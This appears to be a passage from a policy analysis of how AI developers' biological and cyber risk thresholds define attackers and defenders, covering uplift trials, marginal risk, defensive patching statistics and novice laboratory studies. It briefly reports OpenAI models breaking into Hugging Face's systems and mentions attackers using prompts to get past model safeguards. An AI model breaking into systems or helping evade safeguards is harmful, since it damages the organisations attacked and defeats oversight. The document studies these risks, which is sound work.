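The timing invites suspicion, because "could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" is much harder to reconcile with being below a threshold about assisting expert-backed teams than with being below one about replacing a specialist. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. A threshold about assistance could include any model that is a good research assistant, and there are sound reasons to want something narrower. But the test changed in May 2026, so "CB-2 not crossed" doesn't mean the same thing before and after that date.

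Anthropic's September 2026 system card treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Anthropic needs much less evidence for the first judgement because acting on it requires little change. ASL-3 protections are already in place, and Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving them. It can therefore treat CB-1 as reached without proving that a science graduate would succeed.

If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share them with policymakers. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, to security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand the OC4 attackers described earlier. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. They also concern another attacker, who might steal the model or use prompts to get past its safeguards.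 A developer has to specify this attacker too, and he need not resemble the person the model would help.

"Not reached" is also the harder of the two judgements to support. Researchers can give science graduates harmless practice tasks and count how many they complete, but nobody can safely run a novel weapons programme from design to deployment with and without a model. There are also only hundreds of leading specialists in the world, so few are available for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Judging that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore means combining partial tests with experts' opinions about which steps the model still can't supply, and those opinions could overestimate or underestimate the model.

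### The attackers behind High and Critical

OpenAI's cyber ratings have a different gap, since their definitions don't mention an attacker. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model proves it has compromised a system by finding a hidden string, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

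A capture-the-flag score shows what a model can do, but not whom it would help. The harm that OpenAI associates with High is mainly a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Removing a bottleneck to scaling would most help people who already know how to attack but lack the time to do more of it, such as the six-person ransomware group from the previous section. Full automation would also help novices by supplying skills they lack. The High rating therefore covers at least two attackers with very different baselines without distinguishing between them.

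It may also miss a third case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, argues that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything, and that the High threshold would not capture this. The objection is mostly right. OpenAI's phrase "including by automating" could cover other ways of removing bottlenecks, but both of its examples are forms of automation. It is therefore unclear whether a model that made the ransomware group three times as fast, with a person at the keyboard throughout, would count as High.

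Critical covers a wider range of people. An attack that needs "only a high level desired goal" requires no skill from the person who sets the goal, and OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors". When specifying the attacker, skill, staff and time therefore matter much less, and money and access to the model matter more. In practice, Critical covers anyone who can access the model with its safeguards off and pay to run the attack.

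OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter. Someone who checks on an agent twice a day and redirects it when it gets stuck is intervening without guiding each step, and has to know enough to see that it is stuck. Under the looser wording, the attacker who benefits might therefore still need some skill.

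On 7 August, before the designation, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Because OpenAI acted on a possibility, some safeguards started more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for the designation. The standard of proof can therefore affect when safeguards start as well as the choice of attacker. OpenAI has since given the same designation to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it released to vetted customers in November.

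These definitions may change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. It appears not to have published a replacement since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new requirements such as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use) but does not announce new thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers legal requirements in California and the European Union and leaves the older framework in force.

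### Filling in the missing attacker

A company with a vague threshold can still test for a specific attacker if it first writes down a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with an established description of the attack chain. Evaluators then state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools, resources and intentions, and about which vulnerabilities are in scope. They write scenarios that name the attacker, the flaw, the techniques and the likely damage, and look for the steps where the attacker would get stuck without the model's help. The Forum suggests testing the model on those steps and updating the exercise as real attackers change their methods.

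Under OpenAI's High threshold, the right test depends on which attacker the evaluators choose. If they choose the ransomware group, the bottleneck is probably staff time, because six people can work inside only so many networks at once. The test should then measure how many hours of skilled work the model saves per victim. If they choose the novice, the bottleneck is that he can't spread through a network at all, so the test should measure whether he can with the model's help. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, even though the policy's wording is the same in both cases.

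Rodriguez and colleagues describe a more systematic way to look for bottlenecks. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track the price of a basket of goods, and estimating how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes an attacker and how hard it is to scale up. AI matters most where it suddenly makes a demanding stage easy. To judge which attacks were likely, they used Google's records of AI-enabled attacks linked to known advanced groups from more than 20 countries. So although Google's threshold names no attacker, its researchers based their tests on what some fairly capable attackers have done.

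Threat modelling does not determine how much help is too much. The Forum notes that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed definitions, and that companies have to use their own judgement. A policy can specify the novice in all eight fields and still leave open whether an increase from 1% to 3% is a reason to hold back a model.

### Whether any threshold counts defenders

None of the thresholds discussed here names a reference defender or subtracts defensive gains. Several describe how well protected the target is. OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and Meta to a corporate network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. These descriptions set the difficulty of the attack but don't account for a defender who improves with AI.

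One of Meta's thresholds comes closest to comparing attackers with defenders. It covers AI that finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Suppose attackers need 60 days to find and exploit a flaw and defenders need 30 to find and fix it. If AI cuts these times to 10 and 5 days, defenders still patch the flaw first, so Meta's threshold is not crossed. The same model might well count as Critical for OpenAI, whose definition doesn't consider whether defenders are faster. Google's "additional expected harm" could in principle also account for better defences, since expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed, but the wording doesn't require it.

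There are good reasons to leave defenders out of the trigger. Harm can be immediate and irreversible, while a defensive benefit arrives only after someone has found the flaw, written a fix and persuaded thousands of organisations to install it. In biology, there may be no defensive gain fast enough to offset a new weapon. The people who gain may also not be the people who get attacked. A bank's better security doesn't protect a clinic that can't afford the tool. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies prefer capability thresholds because overall risk is hard to estimate. A net measure would add a second uncertain estimate, and a company that wants to release a model would have an incentive to overstate its benefits.

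The case against naming only an attacker is strongest in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting it and fixing it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, for which Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are evidence of the ability that the Critical threshold describes, and OpenAI also uses them to argue for giving the model to defenders. OpenAI's stated worry about High capability is that it may upset the balance between offence and defence, but the threshold measures only the attacker's side, so it cannot distinguish a model that leaves software safer from one that leaves it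 more exposed.

A trigger based on attackers alone seems right, as long as crossing it doesn't automatically cut off defenders' access. A false alarm would then lead to some unneeded review and restrictions, whereas if the trigger also counted defenders' gains, a mistaken estimate of those gains could leave a model with no safeguards at all. A company can consider defenders' gains afterwards, when it decides what the safeguards should be and whom to exempt. Anthropic's risk reports, for instance, have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and the Forum wants companies to weigh benefits to defenders as well.

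Companies now do much of this weighing through access rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes an access programme with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, and Specialized Access is for a small group who test systems such as power grids. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 10 multistage cyber operations, five times each, under different safeguards. The safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access.

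The same model therefore gives an ordinary user, a company's security team and a professional tester very different amounts of help with an attack. The results are much less informative about defensive work. The benchmark tests whether a model can plan and carry out operations, so a security team with Defense Access could fail almost every challenge and still get excellent help with analysing malware. Measuring that help would require a test built around the security team's tasks.

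## Specifying the defender and what counts as a defensive gain

At least five kinds of defender need separate specifications, because each is short of something different. For example, a company's security team, a volunteer who maintains a free software library, and a clinic with no technical staff all do different work.

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. They know their code and can change it, but they have little time, and even a mistaken report of a flaw takes time to read. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers under more stress than ever, partly because they receive a growing number of security reports, many of them written by AI. When Anthropic began reporting flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, some maintainers asked it to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). When other people get a better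 tool for finding flaws, maintainers have more work to do unless they also get help checking reports and writing fixes.

Small organisations without security staff mostly run software that other people wrote, so they can't fix its flaws. They can install updates, use strong passwords and keep backups, if someone knows to do these things and has the time. Many have not planned for an attack. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that only 25% of UK businesses have a formal plan for responding to an incident.

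A security operations centre is a team that watches for signs of an intrusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on about 14 months that researchers spent inside one at a large university. The centre had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. For each alert, an analyst gathers evidence from logs and security tools, decides whether the activity is harmless or needs escalating, and records the result. The bottleneck is the analysts' attention. Analysts also need to know the university's systems, users and recurring false alarms, and a general-purpose AI model doesn't start with that knowledge.

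Well-funded product security teams find and fix flaws in their own company's software. They have the source code, the money to scan it and the authority to change it. Their bottleneck used to be finding the flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck for its partners is now checking, disclosing and fixing them.

National agencies such as NCSC see attacks across a whole country but rarely have direct access to the computers involved. NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 337 of which needed its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Its main bottleneck is getting other people to act. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes how governments and companies rushed in late October to update PHP, a programming language vital to 70% of websites, after the AI-assisted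 discovery of two critical flaws. NCSC sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about flaws in PHP, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. These warnings protect a website only if its owner installs the update.

### The stages at which a gain can be counted

Defensive work has at least six stages, and each one gives a different measure of uplift:

- Flaw found: the number of suspected flaws that someone reports.
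- Flaw confirmed: the number that a person or a reliable test has shown to be real.
- Fix written: the number for which the software's developers have released a correction.
- Fix installed: the number of systems that run the corrected version by a given date.
- Intrusion detected: the share of break-ins that the defender notices, and how quickly.
- Service recovered: the time until the organisation is working normally again.

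Gains at the first four stages leave attackers fewer ways in, and gains at the last two limit the damage when an attacker gets in.

A large gain at one stage can produce almost no gain at the next. Suppose volunteers maintain a program that runs on 1,000 systems. They normally receive 50 reports a year, 80% of which describe real flaws. They have time to check 100 reports and write 48 fixes a year, and 60% of systems install each fix within a month. Then a company scans the code with AI, and the number of reports rises tenfold.

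| Stage | Before | After the AI scan | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported | 50 | 500 | 10 times |
| Reports checked | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| Flaws confirmed | 40 | 80 | 2 times |
| Fixes written | 40 | 48 | 1.2 times |
| Installations of fixes, across all systems | 24,000 | 28,800 | 1.2 times |

Even the 20% gain depends on the volunteers having separate time for checking and fixing. If both come out of the same hours, and a check takes four hours and a fix takes 20, the 50 extra checks use up 200 hours, enough for ten fixes. The volunteers would then write 38 fixes, two fewer than before the scan, and the AI would have made the program's users slightly less safe.

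A tool that helped at a later stage could do more. If it raised the share of systems that install each fix from 60% to 90%, the original 40 fixes would lead to 36,000 installations, a 50% gain even if defenders found no additional flaws.

Counting fixes also has a weakness, because it treats all flaws as equal. If the AI also ranks the flaws well, the 48 that the volunteers fix may be much more dangerous than the 40 they would have fixed without it. The deadline also matters. NCSC said in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, so a fix that reaches a system after a month may arrive too late.

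### What became of the flaws that AI found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has some of the clearest results from a well-funded team. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then scanned the browser with an early version of Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from that scan, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 from the earlier scan.

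Mozilla released fixes for these flaws, and installing them is easier for a browser than for most software. Firefox normally updates itself, and one update carries all 271 fixes, so most users probably received them without doing anything. However, neither announcement gives the number of installations.

Mozilla had AI both times, so the rise from 22 to 271 is a difference between two models, and perhaps between two amounts of scanning, and shouldn't be called a twelvefold uplift. The fixes also don't show how many flaws are left, since OpenAI's researchers later found their 81 with GPT-6 Cyber.

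Mozilla's result fits what Anthropic heard from the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, who received Mythos Preview before any public release. In the first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. These figures count flaws found, and Anthropic passed them on from partners it had chosen. It does not say how many of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs have been fixed. Another partner, Palo Alto Networks, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, which is better evidence of a defensive gain, though its customers still have to install the release.

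Anthropic has published much fuller figures for open-source software, where it finds the flaws and other people have to fix them. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and released fixes for 629. Not all the reported flaws were among those the firms had confirmed, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

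Maintainers fixed 12.4% of the flaws reported to them, but only 1.7% of the candidates. VulnCheck, a security company, used the second kind of denominator when it analysed the project after about five months, and reported that developers had fixed 202 flaws, or 0.8% of the findings. That figure fairly describes how far the whole effort had got, but it is a poor measure of how well maintainers respond, because more than 90% of the findings had not reached a maintainer.

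The ratio of patches to reported flaws has improved somewhat. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, figures preserved on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project. By November the number of reports had roughly tripled and the number of patches had risen more than sixfold. Part of the improvement reflects a change in counting, because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

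In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no known fix more than five months later. Some were surely duplicates or false alarms, since 1,129 of them had gone to maintainers unvetted. But the backlog is large enough to suggest that overload is part of the explanation.

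The dashboard also does not track whether fixes are installed. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, so the figures do not show how many systems became safer.

Companies that scan their own code seem to get further with patching than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, businesses used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others the businesses left unpatched.

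Government teams scanning their own code had a similar advantage. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which nine UK government organisations used frontier models to scan their public code, with help from specialists at NCSC and AISI. They found 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. One of these would have let a stranger run code on a government project's automation server by posting a specially written comment.

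The models' usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding the staff who checked the results. In one team, a person checked every line. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the results to the model, so that team might have found some of its weaknesses without AI. The centre concluded that "Finding isn’t the same as fixing", because each finding still had to go through ordinary review and repair.

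### Trials with people who respond to alerts

The randomised trials of Microsoft Security Copilot, a chatbot-style assistant for security staff, are early evidence about the later stages of defence. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) recruited people from outside Microsoft and gave half of them the assistant. Both groups worked in a copy of Microsoft's security software set up for the experiment and had four tasks: summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and choose how to respond.

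Analysts new to the career gave 44% more accurate answers with Copilot and worked 26% faster, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. The 73% in the headline refers only to choosing the right steps to repair the damage. The gain in accuracy on incident reports was 11%.

Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* describes a second trial, with 147 experienced security professionals. They were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. Beginners in the first trial had a similar gain in speed, but their gain in accuracy was about six times as large.

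This looks like skill-levelling, though it could also be a ceiling effect. If the accuracy figures are relative gains, the beginners without Copilot must have scored below about 69% (1 / 1.44), whereas experienced staff could have gained at most 11% if they scored 90% unaided. The headline percentages don't include the baselines needed to distinguish these explanations, and the two groups took part in separate trials.

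Newer trials have also found gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave administrators problems with sign-ins, device policies and faulty devices. Those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took about 30% less time. Administrators are a useful reference actor for medium-sized organisations, where the person who manages the laptops often handles security as well. But two of the three problems were troubleshooting, so the result is weak evidence of how such a person would handle an intruder.

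*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest effect. Analysts sorted emails that users had reported as possible phishing, and some of the analysts had an AI agent that prioritized the queue and explained its verdicts. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate and identified up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute of work.

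The second figure depends heavily on how long the measurement lasts. Suppose 10 of 100 reported emails are real phishing, and an analyst reads one email a minute. In 20 minutes, she would expect to find two in an unsorted queue. If an agent puts all the phishing emails first, she finds ten in the same time, five times as many. If she has time to read the whole queue, she finds ten either way, but the agent lets her deal with them sooner. A team that never finishes its queue would therefore benefit much more than a team that always does.

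All of these trials come from Microsoft, which sells the product, so they deserve some caution even though random assignment makes the comparisons within each trial fair. The first trials also used a prepared environment, without the local knowledge that analysts at the university relied on. The university researchers watched analysts use an AI assistant on live alerts, which is more realistic, but their field study had no randomised control group. None of the Microsoft results shows whether an organisation suffered fewer successful attacks or recovered from them faster.

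### The digital divide

Most evidence so far is about organisations with security staff. In its 2025 forecast, NCSC judged there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It saw only a "remote chance" (about 5% or less, as UK intelligence analysts use the term) that everyone would have access to AI for defence by then.

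The accompanying press release, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide' created by AI*, describes a divide between organisations rather than systems. But a single organisation can be on both sides. For example, a hospital might scan its new booking website with AI while still running an old computer that can no longer take updates. Better tools for finding flaws do little for that computer. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28% of the public sector's IT in 2024 was "risky legacy" technology.

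By November 2026, NCSC expected well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence. Those with old technology and little money would fall behind and become more attractive targets, according to a summary of its annual review in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). If so, part of one defender's gain may come from attackers moving on to easier victims, who are left worse off.

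An average over all defenders hides this. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 20% chance of a serious breach in a year. Ten large ones adopt AI and cut their chance to 5%. Some attackers turn to the 90 small ones, whose chance rises to 21%. The average falls from 20% to 19.4%, even though 90% of the organisations are worse off.

Weighting by size makes the average look even better. If the ten large organisations hold 80% of all customer records, the chance that a randomly chosen record is in a breached organisation falls from 20% to 8.2%. A government that cares about total records lost could reasonably call that a success, though the owner of a small firm could reasonably disagree. Reporting a separate figure for each type of defender lets readers assess the result from either position.

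Survey figures can also hide the divide or appear to reverse it. In the UK government's 2025/26 survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Yet Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, which summarises the same survey, notes that smaller firms are still less resilient than large ones. Large firms have more staff for attackers to email and are probably better at noticing attacks. An AI tool that improved a small firm's detection could therefore make the firm safer while increasing the number of breaches it reports.

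### Two completed specifications

Most of the eight fields for attackers also work for defenders. The target becomes whatever the defender has to protect, along with a definition of success. Tolerance of being caught becomes tolerance of disruption, because a defender who fears that an update will break something may put off installing it. Defenders also need a ninth field, control over the software, which determines whether they can fix a flaw themselves or must wait for someone else to do it.

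The defenders in the table are a product security team at a company that sells website software and the small accounting firm from the first section, which uses that software. The figures are illustrative.

| Field | Product security team | Accounting firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Can find, confirm and fix flaws in its own code | Can install updates and follow a checklist. Cannot read code or interpret logs |
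| Money | $5 million a year, including $300,000 for AI | $1,000 a year |
| Time | Full time | One hour a week |
| Staff | 20 security engineers, with developers to call on | A bookkeeper with no security training |
| Access to models | The best commercial models, with fewer safeguards through a programme for verified defenders | A consumer chatbot |
| Infrastructure | Full source code, automated tests and a system for sending out updates | A website, 12 laptops and a weekly backup that nobody has tested |
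| Control over the software | Can change the code and release a fix. Cannot make customers install it | Can install a fix. Cannot write one |
| What it protects | 5,000 customers' websites. Success means that 90% run the fix for a serious flaw within 14 days of its confirmation | Its website and client files. Success means installing serious fixes within seven days of release, and recovering from an attack within two days |
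| Tolerance of disruption | Low. A faulty update could take 5,000 websites offline | Can close the website for an evening, except just before a tax deadline |

A model that finds flaws in source code could help the product team a great deal but would be useless to the bookkeeper, who might get more from a chatbot that walks her through testing the backup. But the accounting firm may gain most from the product team's use of AI. If the team fixes flaws faster and makes its updates install themselves, the firm becomes safer without the bookkeeper doing anything. A trial that compared bookkeepers with and without a chatbot would miss that gain, because both groups would receive the same updates.

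## Choosing what the actor has without the AI

The bookkeeper gets the product team's updates whether or not she has a chatbot, so a fair test has to include those updates both with and without the chatbot. Researchers also have to decide whether the actor would have each other source of help without the AI being tested, such as search engines, security scanners, last year's AI model or a knowledgeable friend.

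Six comparison conditions cover most of the choices:

| What the actor has without the new model | Question the trial answers | Actor it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own knowledge | How much does the model add to what the person already knows? | Someone cut off from the internet, such as an engineer on an isolated industrial network |
| The internet | Does the model add anything to what people can look up? | A novice with no specialist tools |
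| Established specialist tools | Does the model improve on the usual tools of the trade? | A criminal group, a security team or a working biologist |
| An older AI model | What does the new release change? | Anyone who already uses AI |
| A freely downloadable model | What would the actor lose if the developer withheld the new model? | An attacker whom AI companies would refuse to serve |
| Help from a human expert | Can the model replace a tutor or a colleague? | A team that can afford to hire, or a novice with a skilled friend |

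The teenager from the first section gets into 2% of unpatched websites with a new chatbot and 0.5% with a search engine and free scanners, a ratio of 4. If he already uses an older chatbot that gets him into 1.6%, the new one adds only 0.4 percentage points, a ratio of 1.25. If a skilled friend could get him into 20%, the new chatbot would help him much less than the friend would.

Comparing a model with no resources at all credits it with information the actor could have found in an encyclopedia, so this condition rarely suits an attacker. Internet access is a more realistic baseline, but a vague one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that researchers still have many decisions to make about such a control group. For example, they must decide whether novices can post questions on a biology forum, where an expert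 might advise them, or only read old posts.

Including specialist tools in the baseline matters most for skilled actors, who already have them. If a free scanner finds 30 of the 40 known flaws in a network and an AI agent finds the same 30 plus four more, the agent's contribution is four flaws for a professional and up to 34 for someone who has never heard of the scanner.

Nobody can withdraw a downloadable model, unlike an older commercial one. An attacker will have it whatever developers decide about their next release, so it is a sensible minimum baseline for any attacker who can run it.

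### Marginal risk

A debate about downloadable models produced one of the clearest accounts of why the comparison matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, studied models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are widely available. They asked how much these models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They call this addition marginal risk, and set out six steps for assessing it:

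1. Name the threat, including the attackers, their resources and their method.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on the defences. Suppose a gang sends 1,000 scam emails a day and filters stop 99% of them, so ten arrive. If an open model lets the gang send 4,000 a day, 40 get through the same filters, and the marginal risk is 30 more scam emails arriving each day. If the filters improve to 99.75%, only ten arrive and the marginal risk is zero, although the gang still sends four times as many emails.

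Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that those six are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong. In biology, one of their examples, open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, but much of it is already on the internet. A researcher who compares the model with nothing and one who compares it with a search engine could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

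They also used the framework themselves to assess two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and existing defences were weak.

The first of these judgements is now dated. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By late 2026 the NCSC was reporting attackers who combined attack frameworks with cheap open models. Those attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, so the reports don't refute the judgement about finding new flaws, but anyone repeating the assessment now would need a different baseline.

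Within months, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, took up the framework. Similar reasoning has since appeared outside the debate about open models, for example in Amazon's cyber threshold, though not necessarily because of Kapoor's work.

Marginal risk is measured against a reference point that can move. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.3 compared with the model before it. After six releases the chance is 2% × 1.3^6, or about 9.7%, but no assessment showed more than a 1.3-fold increase. A company could honestly report a small marginal risk every time. Comparing each model with the tools from a fixed date, such as 2021 in OpenAI's biological threshold, avoids this problem, though it is less informative about what any one release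 will change.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

Two biology studies from February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and seem to disagree. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025 who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, roughly the kind of novice that biological safety thresholds describe. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease.

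Participants were randomly assigned, 76 to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, which had the internet as well as models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. That share was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group.

Those percentages represent four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

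This is a floor effect. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI doesn't help.

The results for the separate tasks provide more evidence. The table shows how many people completed each task, with some counts calculated from the published differences and ratios.

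| Task | Internet group (76) | AI group (77) | Ratio of success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, all but assembling DNA, but none of the differences is statistically significant across all participants. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. In the DNA task, participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones because the models' answers often contained wrong sequences and materials.

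Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they did the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. But it's probably the trial's most useful number, because it draws on 279 completed tasks instead of nine successful people.

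The same statistical model estimates the gain across the three core tasks at only 1.32, partly because AI didn't help people assemble DNA. Multiplying the 1.42 figure across three steps, as if they were independent, would give a gain of about 2.9.

Participants in the AI group also got further on tasks they didn't finish. The researchers split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. That could matter for an attacker with more time than the trial allowed, but less so if the last step is the one that stops him.

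### A trial at the keyboard

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, novices with only the internet got about 5% right and those with AI got over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' numbers of correct answers per wrong answer. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

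The internet-only novices had low success rates in both studies, about 5% in the computer-based study and 6.6% in the lab study, so a higher baseline in the lab doesn't explain the disagreement. Chance doesn't easily explain it either, because if AI had multiplied success in the lab by 3.4, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished the core tasks, and only four did.

A more likely explanation is that the tasks require different abilities. On a typical computer-based test, a participant had to select every correct statement from a list. At the bench, knowing the right answer was only part of the work, because participants also had to keep cells alive for weeks and produce samples that met a measured standard. A novice who gets a wrong suggestion from a model may not recognise the mistake until an experiment fails days later.

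The internet is also a stronger alternative to AI for hands-on lab work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Both had access to its videos, which can show what careful handling looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

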